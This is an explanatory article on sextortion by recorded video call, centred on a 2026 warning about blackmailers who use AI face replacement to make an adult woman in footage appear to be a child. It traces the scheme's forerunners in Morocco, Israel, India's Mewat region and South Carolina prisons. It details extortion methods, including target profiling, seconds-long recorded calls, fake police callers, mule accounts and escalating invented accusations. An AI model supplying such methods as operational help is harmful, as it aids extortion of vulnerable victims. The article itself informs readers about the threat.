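# The AI sextortion scam aimed at wealthy Americans and Israelis

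## What the June 2026 warning said

On 10 June 2026 Ori Segal, the chief executive of the Israeli cybersecurity company Cyvore, described a new blackmail scheme to The Jerusalem Post. A man answers an unexpected video call and sees sexual footage of a woman while the callers record him. They then use AI to make the woman in the recording look like a child, send him part of the altered video, and threaten to report him as a sex offender unless he pays. Segal attributed the scheme to criminal networks in the Middle East and thought both Israelis and Americans should prepare for it.

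This kind of crime is usually called sextortion, a blend of "sex" and "extortion". The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Sextortion*, a guide for the general public, describes it as online abuse in which the perpetrator threatens to publish sexual pictures, footage or similar material unless the victim meets a demand. The demand may be for money, more images or sexual activity. The Association of Rape Crisis Centers in Israel's *Online Sexual violence* similarly defines it as using sexual material to pressure a person into sharing sexual content or doing something else. Segal's scheme fits both definitions only loosely, because the blackmailers threaten to report the man and have invented the worst part of what they would report. To cover it, sextortion has to be defined somewhat more widely, as blackmail that threatens to expose sexual images or sexual conduct, real or invented, unless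 the victim complies.

In Segal's account, the target answers a call and looks at the screen, but sends nothing. Many people who have heard of sextortion will have a different version in mind, in which the victim produces the compromising material himself. *תופעת הסחיטה המינית נפוצה משנדמה. כך תפעלו כהורים* (Livneh, 2026), a Hebrew guide for parents, describes impostors who pose as girls, contact teenage boys, coax them into sending intimate pictures and then threaten to spread the pictures unless the boys pay.

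### The scheme from first contact to demand

Before calling, many criminal groups look through LinkedIn and Facebook to assess possible targets, according to the interview, and they may draw up a psychological profile to choose the best moment. They want "people with something to lose", such as a relationship or a respectable career. Segal singled out high-net-worth individuals (strictly, people with large financial assets), especially those with a partner. The research is easy because so much of the information is public online.

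Segal also expects the group to run something like a "mass market", making a great many calls in a single hour, and estimated the takings at hundreds of thousands of dollars. That volume is hard to reconcile with the profiling, because a caller who studies each man closely enough to choose the hour when he is most vulnerable cannot also ring through a long list, unless software does the studying. Segal may well have meant that, but he was theorising about a group that he described only as well organised, well funded and unafraid of the police.

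The man then receives an unexpected video call request. Segal's advice at the end of the interview covers both calls from unknown numbers and links to private video sessions, so he may have meant that the scammers use either one. When the man answers, the sexual footage is already on his screen. It is unclear from the article whether the woman is an accomplice on a live camera or a clip the callers play. The difference matters little to the target, because the scheme can go forward even if he says and does nothing.

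The article barely discusses the recording, though every later step of the scam depends on it. Segal's description of the shock, in which "you see yourself watching", implies that the callers record both the woman's video and the video from the man's own camera. The man's video is genuine, and the blackmailers apparently don't alter it.

They alter her half after the call has ended. The result is a deepfake, an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. In *זיוף, זיוף עמוק (Deep-Fake), חוק הסרטונים ועקרון הפרשנות המצמצמת*, a Hebrew law article, Ken-Dror Feldman, Nahon and colleagues (2023) write that the technique lets almost anyone fake a situation and place a virtual copy of a person in it. They also mention harmless uses, such as finishing a film scene without calling the actor back.

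Segal said the blackmailers change only the woman's face in existing footage, so that she appears to be a child of 12. This technique, called face replacement, leaves her body, her movement and the setting as filmed. He thought the result looked more realistic than a fully AI-generated scene, and that targets reacted to it more strongly.

Segal's scheme uses deepfakes in an unusual way for sextortion. The FBI's 2023 public notice, *Malicious Actors Manipulating Photos and Videos to Create Explicit Content*, describes people who turn ordinary photographs or videos of a victim into explicit ones. That victim knows what she did and can at least say that the picture of her is fake, whereas the man in Segal's scheme sees a real picture of himself beside a fake picture of a stranger.

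The timing is easy to get wrong because most well-known deepfake calls use a live fake. Ynetnews' *Deepfake video scams emerge as a major cyber threat in Israel* describes criminals who impersonate chief executives, doctors and lawyers, in real time or in prerecorded clips. It reports that Israel's Cyber Directorate was notified of 250 deepfake videos in a year, most of them impersonating public figures. Segal had talked about live fakes before. Cyvore (2025), in a post about one of his television interviews, recounts a deepfake Zoom call that tricked a company into wiring $25.6 million, and says the attackers had spent more than $1 million to stage it.

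Scammers may have used live fakes in sextortion as well. The White Hatter's *WARNING* (2024), from a Canadian online-safety group, describes a man who engaged in sexual activity over video with what he believed was a woman. She communicated only by text, supposedly because her microphone was broken, and the video responded to everything he typed. Two men then revealed themselves and extorted $2,000 in cryptocurrency from him. The group believed the woman was a live AI-generated stream, based on the man's account and how the video kept up with his requests. This evidence is suggestive but doesn't rule out a real accomplice.

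In the June 2026 scheme, the man sees an adult throughout the call and has no reason to suspect that a child is involved. Looking for glitches in the picture would not help him, because the blackmailers alter the video only afterwards. They later send him a message such as "Hey, we have some evidence about you". He doesn't know what it means until they send the altered pictures or part of the altered video.

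For years scammers have sent emails claiming to have hacked a webcam and filmed the recipient in a sexual situation. Schneier's *The “Incriminating Video” Scam* gives a common, simple test for these emails: a blackmailer who really had a video would show a clip, so one who shows no clip has no video. Segal's blackmailers would pass this test because they do show a clip. The clip proves that they recorded the call, but not what the man was looking at, and a frightened person could easily confuse the two.

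In the last step, the blackmailers threaten to report the man as a sex offender unless he pays a fee, and they push him to decide at once. Segal said the aim was to create panic and urgency so that the target hands over a large sum before he has time to think. The article doesn't specify the fee, a deadline or a method of payment.

### Why Segal thinks the accusation works

Segal explained the force of the threat with a Hebrew saying, "Lech tokhich she'ein lecha achot", or "Go prove that you don't have a sister". Becher (2021), in *Prove that you don't have a sister*, explains that people use it when someone makes an allegation without evidence and the accused has to show that it is false.

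The saying doesn't quite fit, because its accuser has no evidence and these blackmailers have a clip. That leaves the target worse off, since much of what the clip shows is true. He took the call, the face is his, and he was looking at sexual footage, so he can't say that he was somewhere else or that somebody forged his likeness. His defence depends on the age of a woman whose name he doesn't know, and the blackmailers have the unaltered recording that would settle the matter.

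Segal's other reason is that being called a paedophile is particularly devastating. A man might pay to avoid that label even if he was sure that no court would convict him. If he has a partner, even the true story would be awkward to tell at home, which may be part of why the callers prefer such men.

Segal believed that the large majority of targets had not gone to the police, for fear that nobody would believe them. He said he was "guessing" that many would pay to put the episode behind them. Both ideas are plausible, but a lack of police reports could mean either that many men are hiding what happened to them or that only a few ever got the call.

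One man's experience did come out, and Segal says it exposed the whole scheme. The man happened to be with his wife during "the interaction". If that means the call, she presumably saw an adult on the screen and could say so when the altered clip arrived, which would have greatly weakened the threat. But the article doesn't make this clear, and "interaction" could also mean the messages exchanged afterwards. The article also leaves out the man's name, the date, the place, whether he paid and how Segal heard of the case.

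### The wider rise in phishing

Segal presented the scheme as part of a broader change in which AI has made criminals more confident and their methods more refined. As evidence, he cited figures on phishing, in which criminals send messages posing as a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access to a device. He said phishing attempts had risen by 2,500% in two years, and credential phishing, which targets login details, by 1,000%. He counted 183 newly reported attempts against Israelis on the day of the interview. The article gives no source for his figures.

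He gave the example of a text message made to look as if it came from the Home Front Command, the Israeli military's civil-defence branch. It led people to download an app that gave hostile actors full access to their phones. He said Cyvore's link-checking tool had helped Israel identify the fake quickly.

The phishing figures, even if they are right, don't measure how often the blackmail scheme happens. Unlike a phisher, the caller in the scheme Segal describes doesn't need to pose as anyone the target trusts, and doesn't want his password. In the interview, Segal connects blackmail and phishing through his general view that people can no longer take for granted who is calling, who sent an email or whom they are talking to on video.

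### Where the headline and the text differ

Segal said that the attempts had so far hit mainly people in the United States, and he predicted that they would soon spread to Israelis. The article identifies no Israeli victim, but its headline, *AI-powered sextortion scam targets high-profile Israelis and Americans*, presents the targeting of Israelis as already under way.

The term "high-profile" also differs from Segal's description. Segal spoke of people with money, and then more loosely of people with something to lose. The second group is far larger and includes many people who are neither rich nor well known, such as a married head teacher or a family doctor.

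The article's short description attributes the warning to "Israeli cybersecurity experts", but the title prepared for social media mentions only one expert, which is correct. Segal is the only person the article quotes by name. About halfway through, the article attributes remarks about LinkedIn, Facebook and psychological profiles to an unnamed "CEO of a major Israeli cybersecurity company", who could be mistaken for a second source. This seems to be Segal again, since he holds that job and the quotations on either side are his. He also co-founded the company whose free tool he recommends in the same interview.

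### The search for a second account

Searches of Hebrew and English news found no other account of the scheme. They did find several reports of sexual blackmail in Israel from the same year, some close enough in date or method that a reader might mistake them for confirmation.

The ynet investigation *כך הפכו סרטונים אינטימיים של חיילי צה"ל לפצצה מתקתקת* (2026), published six days before Segal's interview, examined intimate videos of Israeli soldiers. Impostors posing as young women tempted soldiers into filming themselves and secretly recorded them, and thousands of these videos were available on Telegram channels and websites. The scam aimed at wealthy Americans and Israelis also involves secret recording. In the soldiers' case, the worry was that hostile parties could use the videos to extract security information or even recruit the men as agents.

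*אישום* (Glickman, 2026), a Hebrew court report of 22 June, covered charges against four men accused of posing as women on Telegram and extorting hundreds of thousands of shekels from other men. The defendants allegedly arranged meetings in person, used violence, and threatened to send videos to their victims' relatives and acquaintances. That threat is the traditional one in sextortion and does not require a claim about a child.

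The Jerusalem Post's *State indicts Tel Aviv man for using AI-generated sexual images for blackmail* describes a November case that did involve AI, in which prosecutors accused a 44-year-old man of blackmailing women with sexual images he had made with it.

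## Blackmail by recorded video call, from 2014 to 2026

In the scheme Segal described, the blackmailers need AI only after the call has ended. Recorded-call blackmail, in which scammers draw a target into a video call, record him and threaten him with the recording, was already common enough by 2014 that the Israeli police received dozens of complaints in two months. The scammer then usually tried to talk the man into undressing. By 2021, gangs in northern India needed only a call of a few seconds in which he looked at the screen.

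### Oued Zem

The small Moroccan city of Oued Zem became known for this crime in the 2010s through coverage such as the BBC's *Meet the men behind Morocco's 'sextortion' racket*. A scammer there described the routine to the BBC, and the Moroccan news site Yabiladi repeats his account in *Sextortion victims on the rise and Moroccan scammers are to be blamed*. The scammers searched Facebook for men. As soon as one answered a video call, they played him a recording of a woman from a pornographic webcam site. They asked him to undress and make obscene gestures, recorded him, put the recording on YouTube and sent it to him in a private message. The scammer said he allowed 20 minutes for chatting, 20 for the video and 20 for threats and haggling, and that all the victims paid.

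That boast is hard to reconcile with a later court case. *Young Moroccan Stands Trial for Sextorsion of Over 500 Foreigners* (Ennaji, 2019) describes a 24-year-old from the coastal city of El Jadida accused of trapping more than 500 people and collecting more than 1 million dirhams, about $100,000 at the time. That is roughly $200 a victim, so either most paid very little or many paid nothing. Many of the victims lived in the Gulf states, and others in Jordan, Italy, Britain and Hong Kong. He had them send the money to addresses in Oued Zem. The police caught him after a Gulf businessman learned that a friend in Saudi Arabia was being blackmailed by a young Moroccan.

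Britain's National Crime Agency counted 428 reports of sextortion in 2015 and 1,304 in 2017, and believed the real number was higher. Yabiladi blames Moroccans for most of these cases, but the people it quotes make weaker claims. A British police specialist named gangs in the Philippines as well as Morocco. Wayne May, who runs the online community Scam Survivors, estimated in 2016 that about a third of the scams came from Morocco.

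A woman in a pre-recorded video can't hold a conversation, so scammers had to explain her silence or find a way around it. Abu Dhabi Police's *An International Gang Uses Recorded Explicit Videos to Lure Victims* (2021) describes a gang that added a female voiceover to old sexual clips and filmed men without their knowledge. Payment methods and threats changed too. Police in Oued Zem later arrested a man, a woman and her husband on suspicion of the same kind of blackmail. The main suspect accepted cryptocurrency as well as cash, according to Yabiladi's *Moroccan police bust sex blackmail ring, arrest three suspects*. Get Safe Online's *Beware of webcam blackmail* warned the British public that some blackmailers also threatened to publish the video with a false allegation of paedophilia.

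### The Israeli cases of 2014

The blackmailer in the Israeli cases, reportedly a Moroccan man, posed online as a young Lebanese or Syrian woman. He chatted with Arab men in Israel, including some well-known public figures, and threatened to post sexual videos of them on YouTube. Ynet, which interviewed several victims, described the blackmailer as one person, but the dozens of complaints in two months and the use of more than one cover story would fit a group equally well.

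One victim was an educator from northern Israel. The supposed Lebanese woman asked him to turn on his camera, and on his screen he saw a young woman who didn't speak and claimed to have a problem with her speakers. A couple of days later he received nude photographs of himself, which he said were fabricated, and a demand for $10,000. In a chat that Ynet translated, the blackmailer claims to have filmed his victim performing sexual acts. The victim laughs and denies it, and the blackmailer calls him a liar. The educator refused to pay and went to the police. The blackmailer sent the pictures to the educator's friends and family and published them online.

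A businessman thought he was chatting with a girl from Syria, and when she asked him to undress and perform sexual acts on camera, he agreed. The threats started two days later. He paid $6,000, but he still spoke as if the video could come out and ruin him.

The third man, a public figure from central Israel, had accepted a friend request on Facebook. After they had messaged for some days, the woman asked him to turn on his camera and show himself naked, and he unfriended her. A few days later he received a demand for $2,000 within hours and a link to a YouTube video that showed a picture of him. He got the video removed and paid nothing. He believed the police had ignored earlier complaints because they were neither political nor a matter of national security, so he didn't file one.

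This man told Ynet how hard it was to persuade anyone that the material was fake, and added that "even my wife did not believe everything that was published". The remark more likely means that she doubted him and believed at least part of what she saw, because it came straight after a complaint about not being believed, though in English it could also mean that she took his side. Twelve years before Segal made his point about having to prove that you don't have a sister, this man faced the same problem without any AI being involved.

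Superintendent Galit Winograd, who headed the cyber unit of the police's Northern District, accepted that some of the pictures were fabricated but said that the photos and videos in most of the complaints were real. She gave no figures. Winograd and the victims could both have been right, since the few men who agreed to talk to a reporter may not have been typical of the dozens who complained. Men who had undressed on camera also had a reason to call the recordings fake, which made the men who hadn't harder to believe.

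The same scam also caught Arab men elsewhere. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi men getting caught in cybersex blackmail trap* (December 2014) told victims to collect phone numbers, bank details and the conversations, then approach the police in the blackmailer's country and the embassies of both countries. Few frightened men would do all that. Winograd said that even for the Israeli police, reaching a suspect abroad depended on their connections there.

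### A shorter call in India

The Indian version of the scam is the closest forerunner of the one Segal described. Many of the gangs behind it come from Mewat, a poor region south of Delhi that spans three states. The region includes Nuh in Haryana and parts of Alwar and Bharatpur districts in Rajasthan.

Some of these gangs work much as the Moroccans did. ThePrint's *Social media friend requests, video calls, chats*, an explainer from late 2021, describes a friend request from an ordinary-looking woman, a move to WhatsApp and a video call in which the man undresses. The gang plays an adult video in place of a live woman, without sound, on the excuse that her family might hear. Police sources told ThePrint that the recordings were usually not very explicit, and that men paid anyway because they feared humiliation.

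If a mild recording works, the scammer doesn't need to court the target first. In the faster version, the scammer calls from an unknown number, has an explicit clip already playing when the target answers, and records the screen with the target's face on it. Telangana Today's *Cyber thugs are back with WhatsApp video calls showing porn clips* (2021) describes one such call, which a 35-year-old professor at the University of Delhi received at about two in the morning. He hung up at once but soon received screenshots of the call. He blocked the sender, and an hour later a man phoned and gave him five minutes to pay 20,000 rupees. A journalist from the Delhi area got a similar call that month, followed by a demand for 23,000 rupees. (Between 2021 and 2025, 100,000 rupees was worth roughly $1,100 to $1,350.)

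In February 2022 two men also called Pragya Singh Thakur, the member of parliament for Bhopal from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, and played an obscene clip. Udayavani's *2 held for making obscene video call to Bhopal MP Pragya Thakur* (2022) reports that she hung up when she saw it. The callers then allegedly sent an obscene video to her phone and demanded money. She complained to the police, who within about a week arrested two brothers from Rajasthan, Waris Khan, 23, and Rabeen Khan, 21. Free Press Journal's *2 held for making obscene video call to MP Pragya Thakur* (2022) gives the same details, but both papers ran the same report from the Press Trust of India news agency, so they count as a single source.

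Thakur's case is unusual because the target was a woman and she went to the police quickly, under her own name. It also shows that the victim doesn't have to be sexually interested in what is on the screen.

### Why hanging up doesn't prevent the threat

Some of these calls lasted only seconds. In late 2022 ThePrint sent a reporter to Mewat and spoke to victims and their families. One victim, a 28-year-old man who worked near Delhi, hung up after four seconds. Another, aged 65, received two calls, which lasted seven and three seconds. Both men then faced demands for money.

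A few seconds are enough because the target's camera is already running when he realizes what he is looking at. The caller can save a single frame that shows the target's face beside the woman, and a still picture doesn't show how long the call lasted. Even if he hung up immediately, his relatives would see only that he was on a video call with a naked woman. The accusation at this point is only that he was watching pornography, so he needn't have undressed or spoken.

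The caller also has the victim's phone number, and may be able to find people he knows. The 28-year-old thought the scammer had used his number to find his Facebook account. When he failed to raise the 5,000 rupees they wanted, they sent his family and friends a link. Police sources had told ThePrint a year earlier that gangs usually don't share the videos. Rajshekhar Rajaharia, a security researcher quoted in Telangana Today, thought this was because an exposed victim may give the scammer's contact details to the police. The professor and the journalist both went offline for a while and heard nothing more. But some gangs do carry out their threats, and a man who has just been threatened can't tell whether he is dealing with one of them.

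The 65-year-old paid 10,000 rupees, but the demands continued. On 10 November he left his phone at work and disappeared. His family learned of the blackmail from his call log. He came home eight days later, having spent the time praying at a temple, and apologised to his daughter.

### Callers posing as police and YouTube staff

Police in Mewat described three stages of the extortion to ThePrint. The scammer first asks for money directly. If the victim blocks him, he continues from another SIM card. Finally, someone posing as a Delhi Police officer accuses the victim of watching or distributing pornography and offers to bury the case for a fee.

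A fake YouTube employee often calls as well. He is gentler, and says that the video is already online but can be taken down for a payment. A gang used both characters on a man in Rohtak, Haryana, in October 2023. The man had accepted a friend request from a young woman and given her his number, and he hung up when the video call showed her naked. Free Press Journal's *Sextortion Racket In Haryana* (2023) reports that he blocked the first person who threatened him, then heard from a "YouTube manager" and later an "inspector" from the Central Bureau of Investigation, India's federal investigating agency. The inspector told him to settle the matter with the YouTube manager. The man transferred 221,000 rupees to several bank accounts.

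The two callers supported each other's stories, and each gave the man a reason to pay that didn't depend on the original blackmailer keeping his word. The fake inspector also added the fear of a criminal investigation, which may worry even someone who hung up after four seconds and is confident that his wife will believe him.

The police impersonation can be simple. The gangs use caller names such as "Delhi Police Crime Branch", which appear on the victim's phone through the caller-identification app Truecaller, and they use photographs of real officers. One man used a picture of the Delhi police commissioner. Another, aged 50, had eight phones containing 140 videos and screenshots of victims. IANS's *Sextortion on the rise; Mewat continues to be nerve centre of scammers* reports that his WhatsApp pictures showed senior Delhi officers. In October 2023, police in Nuh arrested six alleged "YouTube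 officers" who, according to The Tribune, were making their calls from their fields.

By 2025 some gangs were going straight from the video call to the fake policeman. The Patriot's *Delhi Police arrests man from Haryana’s Nuh for sextortion* (2025) describes a June case in which a Delhi man received a video call from an unknown woman, which ended immediately. The next caller claimed to be a cyber police officer, and the man paid 39,000 rupees. The Week's *Man loses 14 lakh to sextortion threat* (2025) reports that another man lost 1.4 million rupees (a lakh is 100,000) to a caller who claimed to be from the Crime Branch. It also reports three arrests in Mewat.

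The invented crimes have also become more serious. In 2021 a police officer told ThePrint about a case that seemed bizarre at the time, in which the callers said that the woman in the video had killed herself and asked for money to close the file. According to a complaint reproduced by the Punjab and Haryana High Court (2025), a man received a nude video call on 9 August 2024, and supposed police officers then told him that the woman was dead and that her family wanted 10 million rupees. He transferred about 12 million rupees (about $140,000) between 14 and 31 August. In a Delhi case in 2025, the callers said that the woman was a minor.

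### Who does the work and who receives the money

Police sources told ThePrint that the gangs resemble cottage industries, with two to four people running each scam from a member's home. Some members were as young as 14. One group makes the calls, another opens bank accounts and a third withdraws the cash. The accounts are usually mule accounts, held in the name of someone other than the person who controls the money. Gangs pay people for the use of their identity details or invent the account holder.

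SIM cards serve a similar purpose. In one case the police found that callers had used as many as 1,100 of them in a single handset to harass a victim. The numbers seem to come from all over India, so tracing one often leads investigators to a stranger far from the caller. After a complaint in October 2020, the police took about three months to catch six members of a Bharatpur gang, a delay ThePrint attributes to SIM cards and bank accounts in false names.

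Selling mule accounts has become a business of its own. Lokmat Times' *Over 100 crore cyber fraud racket busted in Rajasthan's Alwar; six held* (a crore is 10 million) describes suspects who registered fictitious firms, opened bank accounts for them and sold the accounts to criminal gangs. The gangs moved money through the accounts before banks could freeze it. One account handled 410 million rupees, and victims had filed 101 complaints about a little over 20 million of that. In September 2025 the Alwar police arrested six more people over suspicious transactions worth 5 billion rupees, and ETV Bharat's *Operation Cyber Sangram* (2025) notes that four of them worked for banks. These sums cover online fraud in general, and nobody has said how much came from sextortion.

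Telangana Today reported that by November 2021 the Alwar police had broken up at least 36 sextortion gangs and arrested 600 people. That is nearly 17 people per gang, several times the size of the teams ThePrint described. The others may have supplied accounts and SIM cards or collected cash. The Delhi Police unit that handled such crimes had made only six arrests over the previous year, in eight cases with hundreds of victims each.

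Arrests don't always lead to convictions. K.P.S. Malhotra, a senior officer in that unit, told ThePrint that many victims refuse to appear in court to identify the video and would rather settle. Victims also declined to testify against a 20-year-old truck driver whom the Rajasthan police arrested in September 2022. His father said the police had framed and beaten his son. Other villagers in Mewat, where most people are Muslim, told ThePrint that the police suspected them because of their religion and poverty. Officers pointed to large new houses that they thought no truck driver could afford. The public learns about the evidence against individual suspects mostly from police statements, and courts may reject some of it.

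ThePrint, reporting from Mewat, found a loose trade without leaders, which anyone with a smartphone and a SIM card could enter. This would explain why hundreds of arrests haven't stopped the calls. Police often announce that they have caught a "kingpin" or a "mastermind", but ThePrint's reporting suggests that hardly anyone fits either description.

### The cases of 2026

Delhi Police units arrested two alleged kingpins from Mewat within ten days in May 2026. One was Abas Khan, 25, from Alwar district. His alleged victim had accepted a Facebook friend request from a woman and given her his number. He saw obscene content during a WhatsApp video call, and the threats began after he hung up. He paid 252,000 rupees in several transfers. Lokmat Times' *Delhi Police bust sextortion racket, kingpin held from Mewat* (2026) reports that officers used WhatsApp data, call records and bank transactions,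 and planned the raid carefully because villagers had resisted the police before. Police say Khan confessed to playing pre-recorded clips and recording the men's reactions.

Arman, a 23-year-old from Rajasthan's Deeg district who had studied commerce, allegedly persuaded his victim to undress during a video call and then demanded 100,000 rupees. The man paid part of it and complained to the authorities when the demands continued. Udaya News' *Sextortion racket busted, ‘mastermind’ arrested from Mewat* reports that the police found 11 SIM cards and nearly 150 obscene videos, about 50 of them showing victims.

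Unlike Khan, Arman seems to have done nearly everything himself, and he took the money in his own bank account. The police arrested him three days after they registered the case. They needed almost four months to arrest Khan, whose trail ran through several mule accounts. The investigations may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a gang can delay arrest by paying for accounts in other people's names.

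On 15 October Punjab Kesari (2026), a Hindi newspaper, reported that the Delhi Police had arrested four members of another Mewat gang that blackmailed people through obscene video calls. A week later the Hindi daily Jagran (2026) described a gang in Alwar that had targeted about 1,000 Bangladeshis since 2024 and taken more than 10 million rupees. The victims paid into a Bangladeshi digital wallet, and helpers in Bangladesh kept a commission and sent the rest to bank accounts in India. The police arrested four men and believed about 20 people were involved.

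The Alwar gangs had worked across borders before. Lokmat Times' *8 arrested on charges of 'sextortion' in Rajasthan* (2021) mentions an Indian man living in Texas who paid about 150,000 rupees and then received further demands. The police put that gang's total takings at 150 million rupees, or about $2 million, well above the hundreds of thousands of dollars that Segal estimated for the group in his warning. A scheme of the size he described is therefore believable, even without new technology.

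### Ordinary victims and rich ones

Most victims seem to lose fairly little. The man who used the commissioner's picture took 3 million rupees from more than 300 people, just under 10,000 each. The Alwar gang also took about 10,000 rupees for each Bangladeshi it targeted. A rich victim can lose more than all of these people together. DailyO reports that a 68-year-old businessman from Gujarat lost 27 million rupees over a few months after one WhatsApp video call.

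It would make sense, then, for a gang to look for wealthy men, as Segal said the new group does. ThePrint's police sources said that gangs preferred married men over 40, who have money and a family to hide things from, and that they studied a man's Facebook friends and posts before contacting him. Khan apparently did no such research. The Statesman's *Fake social media profiles, video call trap used in sextortion case* reports that he told the police he sent friend requests in bulk to random men.

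A gang can combine the two approaches by contacting hundreds of strangers and researching only those who respond. The police sources said that gangs set their demands according to what they knew a victim could afford. If Segal's blackmailers work this way, they could make many calls in an hour and still know a good deal about the men they threaten, because they would do most of their research after they had recorded the call.

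## Threats to report the victim as a child sex offender

Men caught by the Mewat gangs usually fear that their families will learn what they were watching. The blackmailers Segal described also want their victims to fear prison, so they claim that the victims were watching a child. From about 2015, prisoners in South Carolina made much the same claim, without AI, to American servicemen who thought they had met a woman on a dating site.

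Prisoners had blackmailed strangers by post long before that. *The Phone Call from Hell*, Beiser's magazine feature on one of the South Carolina cases, reports that in the 1990s inmates placed personal advertisements in gay magazines, exchanged letters with the men who answered, and extorted those who admitted to being closeted. That method required finding a man who already had a secret, but by lying about a woman's age, prisoners could create one.

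### The South Carolina prisons

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *5 Inmates Among 15 Defendants Indicted for Wire Fraud* describes the method. An inmate with a smuggled smartphone joined a dating site, posing as a woman of 18 or 19, and looked for young servicemen. He sent a man nude pictures from the internet, said they were of her, and asked for nude pictures in return. The same inmate or another one then called the man as her "father" and said she was a minor. The father threatened to tell the police or the military authorities unless the man paid, often supposedly for counselling and medical bills. Sometimes another inmate called as a police officer, threatened to arrest the man and asked for more money.

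According to an Army warrant quoted by Army Times, the inmates exchanged pictures with the men after a few hours or days of texting, and the father contacted them shortly afterwards from a different number. Some of the men hadn't asked for a picture, but they now had one on their phones, and a stranger was telling them it was child sexual abuse material (sexual imagery of a person under 18).

Victims sent the money through services such as Western Union and PayPal to accomplices outside prison, who passed it on through prepaid debit cards or the inmates' own prison accounts. Military and civilian investigators followed these payments in Operation Surprise Party, which began in 2017. In November 2018 prosecutors charged five inmates and ten people outside. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) counted 442 victims across the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps since 2015, with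 losses of more than $560,000, and said it was investigating over 250 more people. Three of the inmates and seven of the others had pleaded guilty by November 2019, according to The Marshall Project's *How Did They Run an Elaborate “Sextortion” Scam From Prison?* (2019).

The arrests didn't end the scam. Army Times' *Prisoner sentenced for sextortion scheme targeting troops* (2024) reports that another South Carolina inmate, Javarius Teague, ran a similar conspiracy from at least 2016 to 2022. Investigators learned of that extortion as early as December 2017, after a serviceman killed himself, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *SCDC Inmate Sentenced To Federal Prison for Laundering Funds Extorted* (2024).

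### What the servicemen paid

The NCIS totals average about $1,270 per victim. The inmates whose cases prosecutors described individually took more per victim. Wendell Wilkins, one of the five charged in 2018, received at least $74,000 from at least 25 servicemen, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *South Carolina Inmate Sentenced to Federal Prison*. Darnell Khan, whom Stars and Stripes (2022) describes playing a young woman, an angry father and a private investigator, took about $62,500 from at least 40 in roughly half a year. Prosecutors gave similar details for Dexter Lawrence, in a 2023 release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, and for Jimmy Dunbar, in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *SCDC Prisoner Sentenced to Consecutive Federal Prison Term* (2019).

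| Inmate | Period | Money received | Victims traced | Average per victim | Federal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkins | Feb 2016 – Jan 2018 | at least $74,000 | at least 25 | about $2,960 | 66 months |
| Khan | Jan – July 2017 | $62,500 | at least 40 | about $1,560 | 84 months |
| Lawrence | March 2016 – May 2017 | $60,004 | at least 25 | about $2,400 | 70 months |
| Dunbar | Sept 2016 – Jan 2017 | $29,598 | at least 17 | about $1,740 | 46 months |

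If the NCIS total includes these four inmates' victims, the four extorted about a quarter of the men and took about 40% of the money, and the other men lost roughly $1,000 each. Prosecutors may have picked the most successful extortionists. The averages in the table may also be too high, since investigators probably didn't find every victim.

The 2021 release on Wilkins lists more than 300 victims and more than $350,000 in losses for the whole scheme, well below the NCIS figures. It doesn't explain the difference, but the average loss per victim is nearly the same, a little under $1,200. A young serviceman could probably get that much money in a day or two. Beiser adds that each case was probably too small to interest the police.

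### Jared Johns

Jared Johns, a 24-year-old Army veteran in Greenville, South Carolina, exchanged a few messages with a supposed young woman on a dating site in September 2018. She told him she would be 18 in a few weeks. He asked whether she was still in high school, and the conversation stopped there. Beiser's account of what followed draws on the texts and the memories of Johns's girlfriend, who was with him when the first call came.

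The caller said he was a police detective and that the girl's parents wanted Johns arrested, but he suggested that Johns try to settle the matter with them and gave him a number for the father. Johns looked up the caller's number and found that it belonged to the local police department. The scammers had falsified the caller ID, so checking the number made their story more convincing.

The "mother" wanted $1,189 to cancel her daughter's phone contract. Johns couldn't remember asking for an explicit photograph, and he asked her whether there was a text in which he had. She didn't produce one, but told him that he had read the girl's age and couldn't claim not to have known. His girlfriend pointed out that he had written nothing sexual and said the police had nothing to charge him with, but he was still terrified of becoming "a registered pedophile" who couldn't go to his child's soccer games.

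The next day someone texted Johns that the girl was going to the police and that he was going to jail. He killed himself within minutes. Johns had post-traumatic stress disorder and had attempted suicide before, so the threat may not have been the only cause. Sharman reports in *Fifth South Carolina Prisoner Sentenced in “Sextortion” Scams Targeting Military Members* that two state prisoners were sentenced for blackmail in a scheme that led a young soldier, apparently Johns, to kill himself.

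### Similar cases in Israel

Israelis have also faced this accusation without the use of AI. The Jerusalem Post, citing a police source, reported that three young men from Beit She'an, one of them a soldier, allegedly posed on an anonymous dating site as a girl who needed money. During the chat, the girl would say she was 16 or 16 and a half. Some men stopped chatting when they heard this, while others continued. One of the suspects then phoned, claiming to represent an organisation that fought paedophiles and helped girls harmed by prostitution. He offered to close the man's case for a "symbolic amount" of 3,000 to 35,000 shekels, depending on what he thought the man could pay.

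The group took more than 100,000 shekels, sometimes by sending a taxi to fetch the cash. Police had identified 15 victims and expected there were others who were reluctant to come forward. Many of those who paid were religious and feared exposure to their families. The men who had continued after hearing the girl's age would have found it much harder to explain themselves to the police than the targets in Segal's scheme would have.

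The Jerusalem Post's *Three men indicted for impersonating women, cops, blackmailing men* describes a group from the Haifa area that prosecutors accused of blackmailing about 60 men. The defendants allegedly posed as women, then as police officers and as the father of a minor who would drop his complaint for money, which is almost exactly the South Carolina method. Because this threat had already reached Israel, Segal's prediction that his scheme would spread to Israelis applies only to the altered video.

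### The Delhi case of June 2025

The South Carolina inmates used texts, pictures and phone calls. The gang that posed as the Crime Branch combined the claim about age with a recorded video call, and took about 1.4 million rupees from one man. In June 2025 the Delhi Police announced the arrest of Vasim, Javed and Khalid, three men from Mewat, and said that Khalid had made the recording.

The victim answered a WhatsApp call from an unknown number. An explicit video was playing, and the woman on the call persuaded him to undress. He later received three videos of himself. The supposed officer then phoned and made four demands, which Lokmat Times' *Delhi Police bust major sextortion racket operating from Mewat, three held* (2025) gives in this order:

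1. 150,000 rupees to delete the videos.
2. 250,000 rupees, after he had said that the woman was a minor and that the man's phone was under surveillance.
3. A further 400,000 rupees.
4. 600,000 rupees to "settle" the matter, because the woman had killed herself and the man would otherwise face arrest.

The man lost roughly $16,000, around 13 times the average loss of the American servicemen. The first demand, about $1,750, was similar to theirs, so most of the difference came from the later demands. Millennium Post's *Mewat-based sextortion racket busted, three held* gives the same four sums but puts the claim about the woman's age before the first payment. If Lokmat Times has the order right, the blackmailers started with a threat they could carry out, because they had the videos, and invented crimes once he had shown he would pay.

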